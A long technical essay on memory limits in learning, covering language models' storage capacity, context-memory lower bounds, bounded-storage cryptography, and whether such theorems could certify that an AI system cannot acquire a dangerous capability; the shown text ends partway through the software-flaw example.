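All these figures measure what training achieved, so they are lower bounds on what the parameters could hold. Better training might store more, and Basareh and colleagues found that a wider search for good training settings greatly reduced the model size they needed. A guaranteed upper limit would have to come from the size of the model's file. With 16-bit parameters, that limit is 16 bits per parameter, more than four times the 3.6-bit figure.

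By this stricter standard, a model with clearly fewer than 500,000 such parameters cannot contain a random one-megabyte key. Even this argument fails for a particular manual, because by Chaitin's theorem nobody can prove that the manual has no description only a few kilobytes long, unless the proof also limits how long it may take to generate the manual from its description.

### Facts take room, skills may not

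Random data takes the most memory to store because it has no shorter description, while a skill often does. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) first found that small transformers can memorize about 0.785 bits of random labels per parameter. They then trained similar models on half of all possible problems in division modulo a prime number.

For the prime 113, the answers to those problems would take about 43,000 bits to store if they were random, or about 55,000 parameters at the measured rate. For several primes, including 113, models slightly smaller than the estimate for that prime learned to divide almost perfectly, even on problems they had not seen. Many small models also learned the rule without first memorizing the training problems.

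Morris and colleagues found a similar shift in models trained on ordinary text. The models memorized individual passages until they ran out of capacity, then began to learn patterns that also helped with new text. A model can therefore be too small to store its examples but large enough to learn the skill they demonstrate.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) compared these two kinds of content in real language models. Its test has 1,400 questions about facts that a model cannot easily work out, such as the founding year of a little-known institution. Among 93 models with published weights, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the logarithm of the parameter count explained 91 percent of the variation in scores. The data did not show newer models doing better than older ones of the same size.

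On tests of general ability, by contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 can match a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023. Li concludes that better training can compress skills but not facts. The factual test was designed to include only facts that resist compression, so it supports the claim about facts more directly than the claim about skills. If Li is right, a model size that is too small for a skill today may be large enough within a few years, though size will still limit how many obscure facts a model can recall.

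### When accuracy requires memorization

A model sometimes has to keep details of its training examples that have nothing to do with the rule it is learning. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, trace this idea to two earlier results. In 2020, Vitaly Feldman studied data with many groups, most of them rare. Accuracy on the rare groups depends on how well a learner does with groups it has seen only once. In 2021, Brown, Bun, Smith and two colleagues constructed a problem of this kind in which every accurate learner has to retain a constant fraction of its training data, even though most of what it retains is irrelevant to the task.

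As in the core problem, some features in each group are fixed and the rest are set by coin tosses. A single example doesn't show which are which, so the learner has to store many that turn out to be random.

Feldman and colleagues ask how this changes with more examples. They measure excess memorization, which is the number of bits that someone who already knows the true rule can learn from a model about its training examples. In their simplest problem, a group consists of points with d features, normally distributed around an unknown center. The learner sees n points from the group and must then distinguish new members from points in a different group centered at zero. The unknown center is far enough from zero that one example suffices for 99 percent accuracy.

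Any learner that beats guessing by a fixed margin needs at least on the order of d/n bits of excess memorization, where d is the number of features and n is the number of examples. With a million features, this is on the order of a million bits after one example, but only 10,000 after a hundred. A simple learner that averages the examples and keeps only about d/n of the features nearly matches the bound for n up to about √d.

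The proof compares the information a model stores about its training examples with the information it has about a new point, which comes only from those examples. Each feature of one point is only weakly correlated with the same feature of another, so after a single example, the model has at most about 1/d as much information about a new point as it stores about the example. Classifying the new point accurately takes roughly one bit of information about it, so the model has to store on the order of d bits about the example. The average of n examples is closer to the center than a single example is, which raises the fraction to about n/d.

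In the problem with fixed features, the amount a learner must memorize falls much faster as examples are added. With n examples, it is about d/4^n bits, up to logarithmic factors, as long as n is small compared with log d. Each new example eliminates about half of the features that only seemed fixed, which doubles the share of truly fixed features among those that remain. The learner then needs only a quarter as many features to distinguish the pattern from chance.

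When the data contains many groups, the amount of information a model must hold about each one depends on how many examples of it the learner has seen, and rare groups require the most. A model too small to hold all this information cannot be accurate on every group, however it was trained. But this result is an average over randomly chosen groups, so it doesn't show that any particular skill is out of reach. In these problems, a smaller model can also reach the same accuracy with more examples, so a size limit based on this argument would weaken as more data on a subject became available.

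## What can a language model not do with a limited context memory?

People often want a deployed model to use something it never saw in training, such as a contract or a list of examples in the prompt. The model's weights stay fixed while it runs, so whatever it learns from the prompt has to fit in its context memory. This memory grows with the text in some models and has a fixed size in others.

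### A cache that grows and a state that doesn't

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, each attention layer turns every token into three lists of numbers: a key, a value and a query. To process a token, the layer compares that token's query q with the key k of each token so far and gives each key's token a weight proportional to e^(q·k), where q·k is the sum of the products of matching entries. The output is the weighted average of the values. The layer needs all earlier keys and values to process each new token, so the model keeps them in a key-value cache, which grows with every token.

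Recurrent and state-space models keep a state of fixed size instead. In linear attention, one such design, the state is a table. For each token, the layer multiplies every entry of the key by every entry of the value and adds the products to the table. Multiplying the table by a query returns the sum of all stored values, each weighted by the dot product of the query and its key (q·k). If the keys are perpendicular to one another and have length 1, a query equal to one of them returns exactly its value. But at most 128 keys with 128 entries each can be perpendicular to one another, so with more keys, some queries return a mix of values. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (Lindqvist and Orvieto, 2026) compares newer versions that let old entries fade or that overwrite what the table holds under a similar key.

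Many recent models combine the two designs. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters and a context window of a million tokens. It has 93 layers, and according to Hugging Face's *kimi k3 bf16 tiny random*, 24 of them keep a cache and 69 have a fixed-size state. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, calls K3 a scaled-up version of the earlier Kimi Linear. In that model, as *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) explains, a caching layer stores a single vector of 576 numbers per token, from which it reconstructs the keys and values. If K3 does the same, its context memory at 16 bits per number is:

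| Part of the memory | Numbers | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Cache for one token | 24 × 576 = 13,824 | 28 kilobytes |
| Cache for a million tokens | 13.8 billion | 28 gigabytes |
| Fixed-size states | 69 × 96 × 128 × 128 = 109 million | 217 megabytes |

The last row is based on K3, which has 96 tables of 128 by 128 numbers in each fixed-state layer. These tables take as much memory as the cache for about 7,900 tokens. If all 93 layers kept a cache, a million tokens would need 107 gigabytes.

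### Copying a random text

Suppose a model with a fixed-size state reads a random string and then has to repeat it. A state of b bits can take at most 2^b values, so the model can repeat at most 2^b different strings. There are D^L strings of L tokens from a vocabulary of D, so the model repeats a random one correctly with probability at most 2^b/D^L.

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved this bound in *Repeat After Me* (2024). It holds for any number of weights and any amount of computation per token.

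For large models, the bound is very loose. K3's fixed-size states contain 1.7 billion bits. A random token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries 16.6 bits, so these states could in principle hold a random text of about 100 million tokens, which is a hundred times K3's context window.

A transformer can copy a string by finding the earlier place where the last few tokens occurred and outputting the token that came next. This fails only if the same run of tokens occurs twice in the string. In a string of 300 random letters, the chance that any run of five letters repeats is below one percent. Jelassi and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can do this with a width that grows only with the logarithm of the string's length. Its cache still grows in proportion to the length, which is close to the minimum set by the counting bound.

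### What trained models manage to recall

Jelassi and colleagues also trained transformers and Mamba, a state-space model, with about 160 million parameters each. The transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba to learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters. After training on strings of up to 50 letters, Mamba failed on strings only slightly longer, while the transformers' accuracy declined gradually as the strings grew. Among models already trained on ordinary text, transformers were better at looking up a number in a phone book included in the prompt, even though the Mamba models were better at predicting text overall.

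Lindqvist and Orvieto showed that much of this gap comes from training. They trained models of about 340 million parameters on ordinary text, then had them predict each token of a repeated passage, given the correct tokens before it.

| Passage length and training | DeltaNet (fixed-size state) | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens, ordinary training | 56% | 95.4% |
| 4,096 tokens, ordinary training | about 50% | 33% |
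| 4,096 tokens, further training on copying | 99.8% | 100% |

After ordinary training, DeltaNet gained almost nothing from reading the 4,096-token passage first, since it scored about 50 percent even without it. Training it to copy fixed this without enlarging its state. The transformer scored 33 percent because the passage and its copy together were longer than the texts it was trained on.

Training on copying reduced DeltaNet's accuracy on text it hadn't seen from 49 to 22 percent. A milder method, which repeated some sentences in the training text and gave more weight to predictions that depend on distant context, improved recall with only a small loss in general language modeling. Poor recall in a test is therefore weak evidence that a model's memory is too small, because further training may reveal unused capacity.

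Lindqvist and Orvieto measured this capacity by showing models random pairs of tokens, then repeating the first token of a pair and testing whether the model supplied the second. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, models recalled about one pair for every 32 numbers in the state, and adding weights made little difference. When copying random tokens, they got about one right for every 30 numbers. Each token carried 12 bits, so the models stored roughly 0.4 bits per number, a fortieth of what a 16-bit number can hold.

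Transformers also need suitable training for this task. In *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026), transformers never learned to recall many pairs when they trained on that many from the start, but succeeded when the number of pairs increased gradually. A fixed-state model with the same gradual training still got worse beyond a certain number of pairs.

A few attention layers can make up for much of this weakness. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) tested small four-layer models on sequences of 32 tokens. The models could recall seven items with one attention layer and ten with two, but using more did not improve recall further. *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026) constructs a recall task that a mixed model can solve with less working memory than either pure design needs.

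### How far can the cache shrink?

Long texts need large caches, so engineers try to compress the caches by dropping tokens or rounding numbers. Haris and Onak (2025) proved in *Compression Barriers in Autoregressive Transformers* that no method can do this well for every input. Let n be the number of tokens and d the number of entries in each key and value. An algorithm that computes every entry of the attention output to within a fixed percentage, with probability at least 9/10, needs on the order of d·min(n, e^d) bits of memory.

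The proof uses the cache to send a message. Alice has a table of n rows with d random bits each. Bob will want to read one bit, but Alice doesn't know which.

1. They agree in advance on n keys that are nearly perpendicular to one another.
2. Alice feeds the algorithm n tokens with these keys, using the rows of her table as values. She then sends Bob the compressed cache.
3. To read row i, Bob uses a large multiple of key i as his query. Nearly all the attention falls on token i, so the output is almost exactly row i.

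Bob can read any bit this way, so the compressed cache must contain information about all of them.

For example, take a million tokens and vectors of 576 entries. If every key has random signs and length 1, the chance that some pair of keys has an overlap k·k′ above 0.35 is less than one in a thousand. If Bob then multiplies his key by 43, all the other tokens together get less than a millionth of the attention. As with the yes-or-no questions in the previous section, 90 percent reliability takes at least 0.53 bits of memory per bit of the table, which comes to 306 million bits, or 38 megabytes. The full cache of keys and values would take 2.3 gigabytes at 16 bits per number, so no method with that reliability can shrink it more than about 60-fold for all such inputs.

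Each query in this proof needs only one token, but that doesn't help, because the algorithm has to compress the cache before it receives the query. *The risk of KV cache compression* (Haverbeck, Posada-Moreno and Amo Alonso, 2026) similarly concludes that once attention can pick out single tokens, a compression method can reliably beat random sampling only if it uses information about future queries.

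### What a looser error allows

*Towards Tight Bounds for Streaming Attention* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a less strict standard of accuracy, which allows an error of ε·‖w‖·‖V‖. Here ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared attention weights, and ‖V‖ is calculated the same way from all the numbers in the value vectors. With a million value vectors of length 1, ‖V‖ is 1,000. If attention spreads evenly over all tokens, ‖w‖ is 1/1,000 and the allowed error is ε. The allowed error rises to 1,000ε when all the attention falls on one token, because ‖w‖ is then 1, so the output is useful in that case only if ε is well below 0.001.

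The memory needed also depends on r, the maximum length of the keys and queries. Longer vectors allow sharper attention, because e^(q·k) can be anything from e^(−r²) to e^(r²). Chen and colleagues found nearly matching upper and lower bounds in two cases:

- **Long vectors.** If r² is between a constant fraction of ln n and half of ln n, the memory needed is about e^(r²)/ε or n bits, whichever is smaller. For a million tokens with r² = 4.6 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 10,000. With r² = 6.9 and ε = 0.001 it gives about a million, as many as there are tokens.
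- **Short vectors.** If r grows more slowly than any power of log n, the number of entries matters. With d = (log n)^a entries and a above 2, the memory needed is about (1/ε)^(1−1/a). With a = 3 and ε = 10^(−6), that is 10,000, while an earlier algorithm's memory grew in proportion to 1/ε, which is a million here.

These figures leave out factors that are small only in theory, and the second case also requires ε to shrink as a power of n.

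The algorithm for short vectors writes e^x as 1 + x + x²/2 + … and splits this sum in two. The first t terms depend only on running totals of products of key entries, which the algorithm can store without keeping the tokens. There are about d^t/t! such totals, so keys with more entries need more memory. The remaining terms are small enough to approximate with a well-chosen subset of the tokens. The proof of the lower bound uses the same split. Alice sends Bob the running totals along with the compressed cache, so he can subtract much of the noise from the other tokens and still read her bits.

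### Producing valid sentences without a memory

Generating new text can take far less memory than copying. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, study generation as a game. An adversary picks a language, meaning an infinite set of strings, from a known list and reveals its strings one by one in any order. From some point on, the learner must produce only new strings from that language. They proved that a learner can do this for every countable list of languages, even though it often can't identify the correct language.

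Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues (2026), in *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory*, proved that a learner with no memory can generate a language in the limit if it may answer with an infinite set of strings and the adversary supplying the examples repeats each string only finitely often. If the learner had to name a single string, it couldn't tell whether that string had already appeared.

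Suppose the languages are the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3, the multiples of 4 and so on. A learner that sees 12 can answer "all multiples of 12", which is correct for every language that contains 12.

In general, the learner numbers all strings and goes through the list of languages in order, up to the number of the string it has just seen. It intersects the languages that contain this string and stops before the intersection becomes finite. If the true language is number z on the list, only finitely many strings can lead to a wrong answer, because each of them either has a number below z or belongs to a finite intersection of some of the first z languages. Once these strings stop appearing, every answer is correct. If the adversary may repeat strings forever, a memoryless learner succeeds only if, for every string, all the languages that contain it have infinitely many strings in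 common.

The learner needs no working memory between examples, but its program, which doesn't count as memory, contains the whole list of languages.

### What forgetting costs

A memoryless learner's answer may cover very little of the true language. If the true language is the even numbers and the latest example is a million, the answer "all multiples of a million" contains only one in every 500,000 even numbers.

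Kleinberg and colleagues calculated the largest share of the language that a learner can guarantee to reach again and again, whichever k languages are on the list. Without memory, it is 1 divided by the number of ways to choose half of k − 1 items, rounding the half down if necessary. For 11 languages, that is 1/252. Remembering the last thousand examples doesn't raise it, because the adversary can put long runs of uninformative examples between the useful ones. If the learner can instead choose which examples to store, four are enough to raise the guaranteed share for 11 languages to at least 1/20, and with nine it can cover essentially the whole language.

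Identifying a language can require remembering details that generation doesn't need. Take three languages that contain the multiples of 3. The first also contains 1, the second 2, and the third both. A generator can always answer "the multiples of 3" and needs no memory. To name the language, a learner has to track whether it has seen neither 1 nor 2, only 1, only 2, or both. If it remembers only its latest guess, its memory has three possible states, which can't distinguish these four situations, so it must fail on some stream. But if a guess may be wrong about finitely many strings, remembering the latest guess is enough for any finite list of languages.

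*Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (Flammarion, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference in bits. It considers languages over an alphabet of k symbols that a machine with at most s states can recognize. A learner with memory polynomial in s and k can eventually describe a part of the language that leaves out only strings of at most 2s − 2 symbols. With s = 20, that part includes every string in the language with 39 or more symbols.

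Identifying the language of an s-state machine exactly takes memory exponential in s, even though about 200 bits are enough to write down a 20-state machine. The learner may see each short string only once, so it may have to remember which of exponentially many short strings have appeared.

### Long inputs and stored skills

The lower bounds for copying and caching apply to long inputs that the model cannot summarize, such as random strings or large tables of unrelated facts. They could support a guarantee that a model cannot reproduce a random file much larger than its context memory if it cannot keep notes elsewhere or reread the file. The bounds are much weaker for ordinary text, because it has patterns that a model can use to compress it.

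The theorems also don't limit what a model can do with skills already in its weights. A model that learned to write software in training can use that skill after a one-line request, which uses little context memory. Even when a model has to learn a new rule from a prompt, current context memories are large compared with the theorems' thresholds. K3's cache for a single token takes 221,000 bits, over five times the 40,000-bit threshold in Raz's theorem for parities of 1,000 bits. If a model had only K3's fixed-size states, the hidden string would have to be longer than about 208,000 bits for the model's memory to fall below the corresponding threshold.

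## Where does a memory limit already serve as a guarantee?

Cryptographers have based security proofs on memory limits since the 1990s. In bounded-storage cryptography, an attacker has unlimited computing power but can store only a certain number of bits. The designer of a scheme proves that no method lets an attacker within that limit learn the secret.

### A broadcast too long to record

Claude Shannon proved that a cipher can be perfectly secure only if its secret key is at least as long as the message. Maurer avoided this requirement in *A Provably-Secure Strongly-Randomized Cipher* by using a short key and a huge public string of random bits. The cipher is secure with high probability unless the attacker performs an infeasible amount of computation. In 1992 Maurer proposed relying only on the attacker's limited memory, with a string that the attacker can read but not store.

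Suppose a secret key shared by two users tells them to note the bits at 100 positions of a random broadcast and add them modulo 2. An attacker who recorded a random half of the broadcast has all 100 bits with probability about 2^(−100), and if even one is missing, the attacker can only guess the sum, with a 50% chance of being right. Learning the key afterwards doesn't help, because the attacker can no longer recover the missing bits. But an attacker could instead store sums or any other function of the bits, so a proof has to cover every possible way of compressing the broadcast.

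Cachin and Maurer gave such a proof in *Unconditional Security Against Memory-Bounded Adversaries* (1997). An attacker who stores m bits about an n-bit broadcast still lacks almost n − m bits of information about it. The attacker therefore also lacks a certain share of the information in the bits at randomly selected positions. The users then compress their selected bits with a randomly chosen hash function. If the result is short enough, the attacker knows almost nothing about it.

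In the main example, a satellite broadcasts 16 gigabits per second for a day, and the attacker can store 100 terabytes. Two users who share a 102-bit key store up to 10 gigabytes each and obtain about 6 megabytes of secret bits for encrypting messages. The attacker knows practically nothing about these bits, except with probability about 10^(−4).

Users who share no key can each store the bits at random positions in the broadcast, announce those positions afterward and use the bits they have in common. If the broadcast runs at 40 gigabits per second for about two days and the attacker can store half a petabyte, each user needs about 39 gigabytes of storage to obtain a 61-kilobyte secret.

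*Hyper-encryption and everlasting security* showed that users can reuse the same key for exponentially many messages. All these schemes still need a broadcast longer than the attacker's memory.

### Raz's encryption scheme

Raz removed that requirement with an encryption scheme based on the parity theorem. It works as follows:

1. Alice and Bob share a random secret key of n bits.
2. To send one message bit, Alice picks a new random string of n bits and sends it openly.
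3. Both compute the mask, which is the parity of the key bits at the positions where the random string has a 1.
4. Alice adds the mask to the message bit modulo 2 and sends the result. Bob adds the mask again and gets the message bit back.

Suppose the key is 1011 and Alice wants to send a 1. She picks the string 1100, which selects the first two key bits, 1 and 0. The mask is their parity, 1, so she sends 1 + 1 = 0. Bob computes the same mask and recovers 0 + 1 = 1.

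An eavesdropper who sees the string 1100 and the encrypted bit 0, but not the message, learns nothing about the key. If the eavesdropper later finds out that the message was 1, they can infer that the mask was 1 and so the first two key bits differ. This leaves 8 of the 16 possible keys. If Alice's next string is 0110, four of those keys give the mask 0 and four give 1, so the eavesdropper can only guess the new mask.

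An eavesdropper can solve for the key with four independent equations of this kind, which take only 20 bits to store. The scheme offers no protection at this size, since n²/25 is less than one bit when n is 4.

The theorem applies to long keys and assumes the worst case, in which the attacker learns every earlier mask. Each use of the key then gives the attacker one parity sample, so until the key has been used exponentially many times, an attacker with less than n²/25 bits of memory has almost no chance of finding it or of predicting the next mask better than a coin toss.

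An attacker who can only guess the earlier messages has a harder task. If each guess is right 60 percent of the time, independently of the others, the attacker has to learn a parity from noisy labels. Garg and colleagues proved a bound for this problem that grows as the accuracy of the guesses falls toward 50 percent.

### What the two approaches cost

Raz's threshold requires a key of about 148 million bits against the attacker with 100 terabytes. At the speed of the satellite in the first example, the requirements compare as follows.

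| | Cachin and Maurer | Raz |
|---|---|---|
| Shared key | 102 bits | 18.5 megabytes |
| Time to send one secret bit | one day | about 0.01 seconds |
| Time to send 6 megabytes | one day | about five days |

Raz's scheme is much faster for short messages because the users' work grows only as the square root of the attacker's memory. But each message bit requires a new string of n bits. Raz notes that the advantage disappears for messages of n bits or more, since encrypting n bits takes n² steps, again more than the attacker's memory. In this example, the broadcast is already faster for messages above roughly 10 million bits.

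### Ordinary encryption against attackers with little memory

Most encryption relies on a block cipher such as AES, which uses a secret key to turn each 128-bit block into another. In randomized counter mode, the sender picks a random block, encrypts it, and uses the output as a mask for the message. If the sender picks the same random block twice, the mask repeats. Adding the two encrypted messages then cancels the mask and reveals the sum of the original messages.

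There are N = 2^128 possible blocks, so a repeat becomes likely after about 2^64 messages. But the attacker can notice the repeat only if they stored the earlier block. An attacker who sees Q messages but can store only S blocks catches a repeat with probability around Q·S/N.

*Tight Time-Memory Trade-Offs for Symmetric Encryption* (Jaeger and Tessaro, 2019) proved that even a cleverer attacker's advantage over guessing is at most on the order of √(Q·S/N). Some of its results, including those for ciphers that never give two blocks the same output, depend on a conjecture in combinatorics. *On the Streaming Indistinguishability of a Random Permutation and a Random Function* (Dinur, 2020) removed the need for the conjecture and lowered the bound to the order of log Q·Q·S/N.

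Suppose the attacker stores 2^40 blocks, about 18 terabytes, and sees 2^64 messages. The simple attack has an advantage of about 2^(−24). Jaeger and Tessaro's bound is 2^(−12), while Dinur's is about 2^(−18) if its constant is 1.

Dinur also considered an attacker who can reread the stream. Reading it P times raises the bound only by a factor of P, the same as seeing P times as many new blocks. Rereading helps far more in parity learning, where a learner with little memory can find the string in about 3n passes.

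Counter mode benefits from a memory limit only if the limit is well below 2^64 bits. Tessaro and Thiruvengadam, in *Provable Time-Memory Trade-Offs*, cite an estimate that one US government data center in Utah stores 2^67 bits, or 18 exabytes. Their 2018 scheme remains secure against attackers with nearly 2^128 bits of memory. For each message, it applies the cipher to many random blocks and compresses the outputs into one mask. The complete table of the cipher's outputs serves the same purpose as Maurer's broadcast, since it is too large for the attacker to store and each mask depends on a small, random fraction of its entries.

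Tessaro and Thiruvengadam could prove security for about 2^192 messages with 4,096 cipher calls per message. Dai, Tessaro and Zhang analyzed the same construction more closely in *Super-Linear Time-Memory Trade-Offs for Symmetric Encryption* and found that k calls per message are enough for about (N/S)^(k−1) one-block messages, where S is now the attacker's memory in bits. For S = 2^67, four calls are enough for 2^183 messages, ignoring constant factors.

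Raz's parity mask would be far too expensive here, because each mask would combine about half of the 2^128 table entries.

These results are weaker than the bounded-storage theorems in that they assume nobody can distinguish the block cipher from a random function or permutation, which no one has proved for AES or any other practical cipher. The memory limit improves the guarantee, but the guarantee still depends on this computational assumption.

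### Testing whether a device is quantum

A more recent protocol, from *How to Verify that a Small Device is Quantum, Unconditionally* (Malavolta and Mour, 2025), uses Raz's theorem to check whether a machine is a quantum computer. A tester picks a random n-bit string and sends the device parity samples one at a time. The device starts with a superposition of all strings of n + 1 bits. For each sample, it measures one parity of that superposition and reports the result.

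At the end, the superposition contains only two strings, and their sum reveals the tester's secret. By Raz's theorem, a classical device with less than n²/20 bits of memory almost certainly cannot compute the secret, so it almost certainly does not have both strings. The tester then asks a question that a quantum device can answer correctly more often than a classical device that lacks one of the strings, and the quantum device does this without learning the secret.

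An honest device needs n + 2 qubits, and n has to be about 400,000 to rule out a classical cheater with a gigabyte of memory. Malavolta and Mour's second protocol has a much larger gap between the memory an honest device needs and the memory a cheater would need. The honest device and the tester each need memory that grows only as a power of log n, while a cheater with almost n bits still fails. As in Maurer's scheme, the tester sends more random bits than the cheater can store.

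### Why these guarantees hold

In each bounded-storage scheme, the designer creates the learning problem that the attacker has to solve. This makes it possible to satisfy the assumptions of the theorem:

- The designer draws the secret at random. The parity theorem is an average over all keys, so it wouldn't protect a key that the attacker could guess from a list of common passwords.
- The designer controls everything the attacker sees. In Raz's scheme, the attacker must not be able to choose the strings. If Bob revealed the mask for any string that someone sent him, n strings with a single 1 would give away the whole key. The strings also have to disappear after use. If they stayed in a public archive, an attacker who had noted one mask bit per use could reread them and find the key with on the order of n·log n bits of memory.
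- The designer defines success as guessing the key or the next mask. Both are exact events with a probability that a theorem can bound. An attacker who reads the message on Bob's screen hasn't succeeded in this sense, and the theorem doesn't exclude it.

### The memory ceiling

No theorem shows that the attacker's memory is as small as the designer assumes. In *Keyless secrecy against bounded adversaries*, Broadbent, Kapshikar and Rochette (2026) point out that users cannot verify such a limit and may not be able to enforce it, and that the limit weakens as storage technology improves.

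Raising the assumed memory limit also places a burden on users. Cachin and Maurer call it a drawback that the attacker's costs grow only in proportion to the storage required. If an attacker's storage doubles, users of Cachin and Maurer's scheme need a broadcast about twice as long, and users of Raz's scheme need a key 41 percent longer. With an ordinary cipher, by contrast, one extra key bit doubles the work of trying every key.

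The memory limit only has to hold during transmission. An attacker who buys more storage after a satellite broadcast cannot recover the data they did not store, so earlier messages stay secret. Raz's scheme gives less protection if the key leaks later, because an attacker with 100 terabytes could have stored about 6 million encrypted bits with their random strings, and the key would decrypt all of them.

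Some schemes limit quantum memory instead, because qubits are much harder to store than ordinary bits. *Cryptography in the Bounded Quantum-Storage Model* (Damgård, Fehr and colleagues, 2005) describes protocols in which honest users need no quantum memory, but a cheater has to store at least half of the transmitted qubits.

Broadbent and colleagues replace the memory limit with a deadline. Alice encodes her message in qubits, and Bob rejects it if it arrives late. An attacker who intercepts the qubits can therefore perform only a limited number of operations before passing them on, but has unlimited time and memory afterwards. For any polynomial limit on those operations, there is a scheme that lets Alice and Bob communicate without a secret key. Under this scheme, Bob almost never accepts a wrong message, and the attacker learns almost nothing from a message Bob accepts.

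This cannot work with ordinary bits, because an attacker could copy the message, forward the original on time and decode the copy later. Bob can enforce the deadline himself, but he still has to assume a limit on how many operations the attacker can perform before then.

### The constants

Raz's theorem doesn't specify how many times a key of a given length can be used safely. For a 1,000-bit key and an attacker just below the memory threshold, his proof covers 65,536 samples, which is enough for only 8 kilobytes of messages. The designer can make up for this with a longer key, and a 52-kilobyte key is plenty against an attacker with a gigabyte of memory.

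Cachin and Maurer give explicit figures, but their error probability of 10^(−4) is high for cryptography. The storage each user needs grows with the inverse square of this probability, so lowering it to 10^(−6) would take 10,000 times as much. Each user would then need about 100 terabytes, the same amount the attacker has.

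## Could such a proof certify that an AI cannot learn a dangerous skill?

A certificate is a proof, with every assumption checked, that a given system cannot acquire a given capability. Bounded-storage encryption comes close to providing one for a single capability, working out a random key, because the designer builds the learning problem to fit the theorem. Nobody designs the problem of finding flaws in software, so a certificate for a skill like that would require showing that the problem already fits the theorem. Most skills don't fit, and some couldn't however strong the theorems became.

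### What a certificate would need

A memory bound such as Raz's applies to a real system only if six conditions hold:

1. The skill amounts to learning a random hidden rule from a concept class. Chance has to pick the rule after the system's program is final, and having the skill has to mean identifying the rule or predicting its labels.
2. The memory limit covers everything the system can write to and later read, and the system cannot get around it.
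3. Data reach the system only as the theorem assumes. In Raz's theorem, the inputs are random, and the system sees each one once and cannot choose it.
4. The system has no other information about the rule, whether from its training, its users or the internet.
5. The theorem has explicit constants, so that it gives numbers for this particular system.
6. The remaining chance of success is low enough to prevent harm.

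If the designer draws the rule after training has ended, only the context and other writable storage count as memory. The model's fixed weights don't count, however many there are, because they are part of its program and the theorem already covers every program. For Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, the memory that counts is an estimated 28 gigabytes of context for a million tokens, plus any files it can write.

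Raz's theorem limits a learner's average chance of success over all hidden strings, which also limits its chance on nearly every individual string. If the average is 2^(−100), the chance can exceed 2^(−50) for at most one string in 2^50.

Explicit constants matter most when the system can reread its data. The bound Lyu and colleagues proved for three passes over the data does not rule out anything for strings short enough to physically exist.

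The more often the system can try, the lower the remaining chance of success per attempt has to be. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024), an early guide to arguing that an AI system is safe, gives 0.1 percent as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe over a period of use. If a system makes 10,000 attempts in that period and one success is enough for a catastrophe, each attempt can have at most about a one in 10 million chance of succeeding.

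### Three cases

Three capabilities compare with these conditions as follows.

| Condition | Working out a random key | Reciting a fixed text | Finding software flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random hidden rule | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Complete memory limit | Passes if hardware enforces it | Fails unless the limit is smaller than the text | Fails, because very little memory is enough |
| Restricted data | Passes if the system can neither choose nor reread the data | Fails if anyone can supply the text | Fails if the system can run the software |
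| No other information | Passes | Fails for a public text | Fails, because programming knowledge helps |
| Explicit constants | Passes | Passes only for random texts | No bound to apply |
| Low enough chance of success | Passes | Fails, because a summary may do the same harm | Fails, because one flaw may be enough |

### A random key

If a system sees nothing that depends on the key, no memory theorem is needed, because a guess at a random 128-bit key is then right with probability 2^(−128), however much memory the system has. The theorem matters when the system can observe the key being used. In Raz's encryption scheme, for example, an observer who learns the messages gets one parity sample per message bit.

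An AI accelerator such as Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, or 6.4 × 10^11 bits. The threshold of n²/25 bits exceeds this only when n is above 4 million. The same calculation for other amounts of memory gives these approximate key lengths.

| Writable memory | Minimum key length | Size of the key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte | 14,100 bits | 1.8 kilobytes |
| 1 gigabyte | 447,000 bits | 56 kilobytes |
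| 80 gigabytes (one accelerator) | 4 million bits | 500 kilobytes |
| 640 gigabytes (eight accelerators) | 11.3 million bits | 1.4 megabytes |
| 8 petabytes (100,000 accelerators) | 1.26 billion bits | 158 megabytes |

The constants that weaken the bound for a 1,000-bit string don't matter for a key of 4 million bits. If the observer has 80 gigabytes of memory, the bound for that key holds for up to 2^65,000 samples, according to the formula at the end of Raz's proof. Nobody could ever collect that much data, so no limit on the amount of data is necessary.

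The memory count, however, has to be right. Memory-efficient elimination needs about n²/4 bits, which is 6.25 times the threshold for any key length. For a key of 4 million bits, that is 500 gigabytes, so seven accelerators can together hold the equations. They would need about 8 million samples, or 4 terabytes of data. A certificate based on one accelerator's memory therefore doesn't hold if the system can also use the other seven in the same server.

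The scheme is also expensive for its users, since sending one kilobyte with a key of this length takes 4 gigabytes of traffic.

### A fixed technical text

Suppose the capability is reciting a particular one-megabyte manual. This doesn't meet the condition that the hidden rule be random, because the manual's text is fixed. The system's program could contain the text or a short description of it, and by Chaitin's theorem it may be impossible to prove that no short description exists.

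If the one-megabyte text were random, a counting argument would give an explicit limit, but only for systems with less than one megabyte of storage. An 80-gigabyte accelerator can hold 80,000 such texts. Learning a text also lacks the steep trade-off between memory and examples that makes parities hard to learn. Each page is part of the answer, so a system with one megabyte of memory can learn the whole text in one reading.

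Proving that a system cannot recite a dangerous manual from memory would also fail to rule out most of the danger. A user could paste the manual into the prompt, or the system could look it up. A one-page summary of the crucial steps takes only a few kilobytes and might do as much harm as the full text.

### Flaws in software

One could state flaw-finding as a learning problem in which each input is a program, labeled by whether it has a flaw. For example, a program might be labeled "flawed" if some 100-byte file makes it crash within a billion steps. This definition determines the label of every program, so the concept class contains a single rule, which has a short description.

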